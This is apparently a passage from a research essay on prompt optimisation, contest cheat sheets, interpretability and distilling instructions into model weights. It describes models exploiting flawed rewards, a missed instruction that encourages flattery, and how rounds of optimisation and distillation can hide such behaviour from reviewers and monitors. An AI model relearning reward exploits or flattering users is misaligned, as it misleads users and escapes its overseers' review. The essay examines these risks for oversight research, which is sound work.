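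The sheet in Saha's *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives sound mathematical reasons for answering "false". It lists nine operations and a quick way to test whether an equation holds for each. For example, when $a * b$ always equals $a$, any expression equals its leftmost letter, so an equation holds if its two sides start with the same letter. The model should answer "false" if one of the nine operations satisfies the first equation but not the second, and "true" otherwise. A "true" answer will sometimes be wrong because nine operations cannot provide every counterexample.

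Saha's sheet came 85th of 1,061, with an average accuracy of 57.7%. The results varied widely between the three models that used it.

| Model | Normal problems | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.8% | 74.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 56.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.0% | 51.0% | 65.8% |

Saha suggests that Gemma did best on the extra-hard problems because it followed the procedure, while the larger GPT-OSS second-guessed it. Saha's other scores, including F1 scores for "true" answers, suggest the opposite. F1 here combines how many of the true implications a model found with how often it was right when it answered "true".

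GPT-OSS's F1 score of 66.4% and accuracy of 49.7% match those of a model that always answers "true", which is the sheet's default answer. Gemma's F1 score of 48.4% implies that it called about two-thirds of the true implications false. A model that applies the procedure correctly never makes that mistake, so Gemma seems to have done better by departing from the instructions. The sheet's author knew its full text but still appears to have misjudged how the models used it.

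Editing a sheet can have equally surprising effects. Cázares revised one mainly by moving a check for true implications ahead of a table of counterexamples. In Cázares's tests on 400 problems, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 79.3%, but on the official evaluation the revised sheet scored 55.5%, compared with 65.3% for the old one. The revised sheet was also longer, so the new order may not explain the whole difference. Another sheet by Cázares, with more elaborate rules, made Llama answer "false" to every problem.

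In June, Tao (2026) reported in *Modular Arithmetic Challenge* that the first stage had produced several cheat sheets that worked with reasonable accuracy, and that the winning ones were public. The contest's second stage changed the rules so that every answer needs a proof or counterexample that Lean can check (SAIR, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge — Equational Theories — Stage 2*). Kissas (2026), in *Rózsa*, describes a Python program that solved 199 of the 200 problems in the main evaluation and came sixth. Its certificates justify each answer separately, so nobody has to trust a general rule about which implications tend to be true.

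### Text whose effect differs from its meaning

The instructions in these studies are readable because people or language models wrote them. The objective of prompt optimisation does not require readability, so an optimiser that chooses tokens only by their effect on the output can arrive at gibberish that works. According to *Intriguing properties of language models*, a project page from George Washington University, nonsensical strings can often replace normal prompts and produce the same behaviour. In one example, the question "What are the risks of AI?" and a jumble of fragments from several languages both lead the model to start listing problems with AI.

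Biddulph and Carroll never got completely unintelligible instructions from GEPA. In a post announcing an earlier version of the paper, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph, 2026), Biddulph does not expect any unless someone specifically trains the model that writes the instructions to make them illegible. Biddulph also suggests using reinforcement learning to make that model a better optimiser. If the reward were only the score that the instructions achieve, the training would do nothing to keep them readable, so a developer would need to check that they stayed that way.

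Text can also be easy to read without showing the reader what effect it will have on a model. For example, Agrawal and colleagues lowered GPT-5 Mini's mathematics score with statements about honey and dolphins.

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi et al., 2021) found a related mismatch in "continuous prompts", which are lists of numbers that a model receives in place of ordinary tokens. A researcher can read such a prompt by replacing each list with the token whose own numbers are closest. Some prompts worked well for one task even though their nearest tokens described a different or even contradictory task. These prompts performed within about 2% of the best ones found in the study.

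That study shows that a fluent translation of a model's numbers into words can be wrong. It does not show that ordinary instructions often have the opposite effect to their plain meaning, because the model received the numbers and not the misleading text. Mistranslation is less of a risk for GEPA's instructions than for attempts to explain weights, because the model reads the same instructions as the person does.

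### What people can read in the weights

Researchers can now interpret more of a neural network than the comparison with a file of numbers suggests. Much of this work concerns neurons, the units that make up a network. On the standard view, a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so its activation is hard to interpret on its own.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. The estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative can still qualify. Researchers at Anthropic similarly reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part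 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

Knowing what individual neurons do is not enough to explain how the network reaches an answer. In a medical model, one neuron might respond to mentions of surgery and another to swelling. To predict the model's diagnosis, a person would also need to know how thousands of such signals combine. Neurons whose function is unknown might matter too, even if they are a small minority.

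Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team will concentrate on safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. The team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

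Weights are therefore easier to read than their reputation suggests, but what can be read from them is still far from complete. Weights are also hard to edit. A developer can retrain a model to stop it from using an exploit, but the same weights serve many purposes, so retraining may change other behaviour. Instructions are clearly easier to edit, although leftover wording and the order of the rules can prevent an edit from working as intended.

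Interpretability tools, which read activity inside a network, could also reveal what the instructions leave out. A commenter on Biddulph's post suggested running two versions of a model on the same material, one trained with reinforcement learning and one following optimised instructions. Researchers would average the difference in their activations and use the tools to describe it. If the description pointed to a strategy missing from the instructions, they could add it and continue optimising. Biddulph replied that approaches like this were worth trying.

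### Putting the instructions back into the weights

Long instructions cost money because the model has to process them with every request. A commenter on the same post proposes distilling cleaned instructions into the weights, so that the model behaves as if it had been given them. The commenter also mentions a simpler way to save money, which is to store and reuse the computations for the instructions. Zhou and colleagues distilled their rules into a small model in much the same way as the commenter proposes.

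Suppose a developer adjusts the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ to minimise

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Only the first model reads the instructions $z$. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, the two models would behave identically on every prompt that the average covers. In practice $\varepsilon$ will be positive. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the models' rates of giving any kind of response, averaged over those prompts, differ by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, for example, the difference is at most ten percentage points.

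The average divergence can be small even if the new model fails on rare prompts. If it behaved completely differently on one prompt in a thousand, a divergence of 5 on that prompt would add only 0.005 to $\varepsilon$. The inequality also doesn't cover kinds of prompt that the developer left out. If none of the prompts involved children, a distilled medical model might respond to questions about them quite differently from the model that read the instructions.

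Distillation affects the four tests differently. People can still read the text, but it now describes what the developer wanted the weights to learn and is not part of the running model's input. Predictions based on the text are reliable only to the extent that the two models behave alike. The text may also be incomplete, because training may have changed behaviour that it does not mention. Editing the text does not change the model until the developer distils it again.

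Further training can also weaken the connection. Zhou and colleagues followed distillation with reinforcement learning to improve accuracy. If a developer did that with the flawed rewards that Biddulph and Carroll used, the model could relearn the exploit in its weights while the cleaned instructions stayed the same.

Repeated rounds of optimisation and distillation can also hide problems from reviewers. Suppose a reviewer misses a phrase that encourages flattery, and the developer distils the instructions into the model. The next round starts from a model that already flatters users, so the new instructions don't have to mention flattery. A reviewer who reads only the latest instructions would find nothing wrong.

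A developer can limit these problems by keeping the original weights and every version of the instructions. To remove a rule, they could then edit the text and distil it again, starting from the original weights. They could also run the original model with the instructions alongside the distilled model on unusual prompts, to find where the distilled model differs from it.
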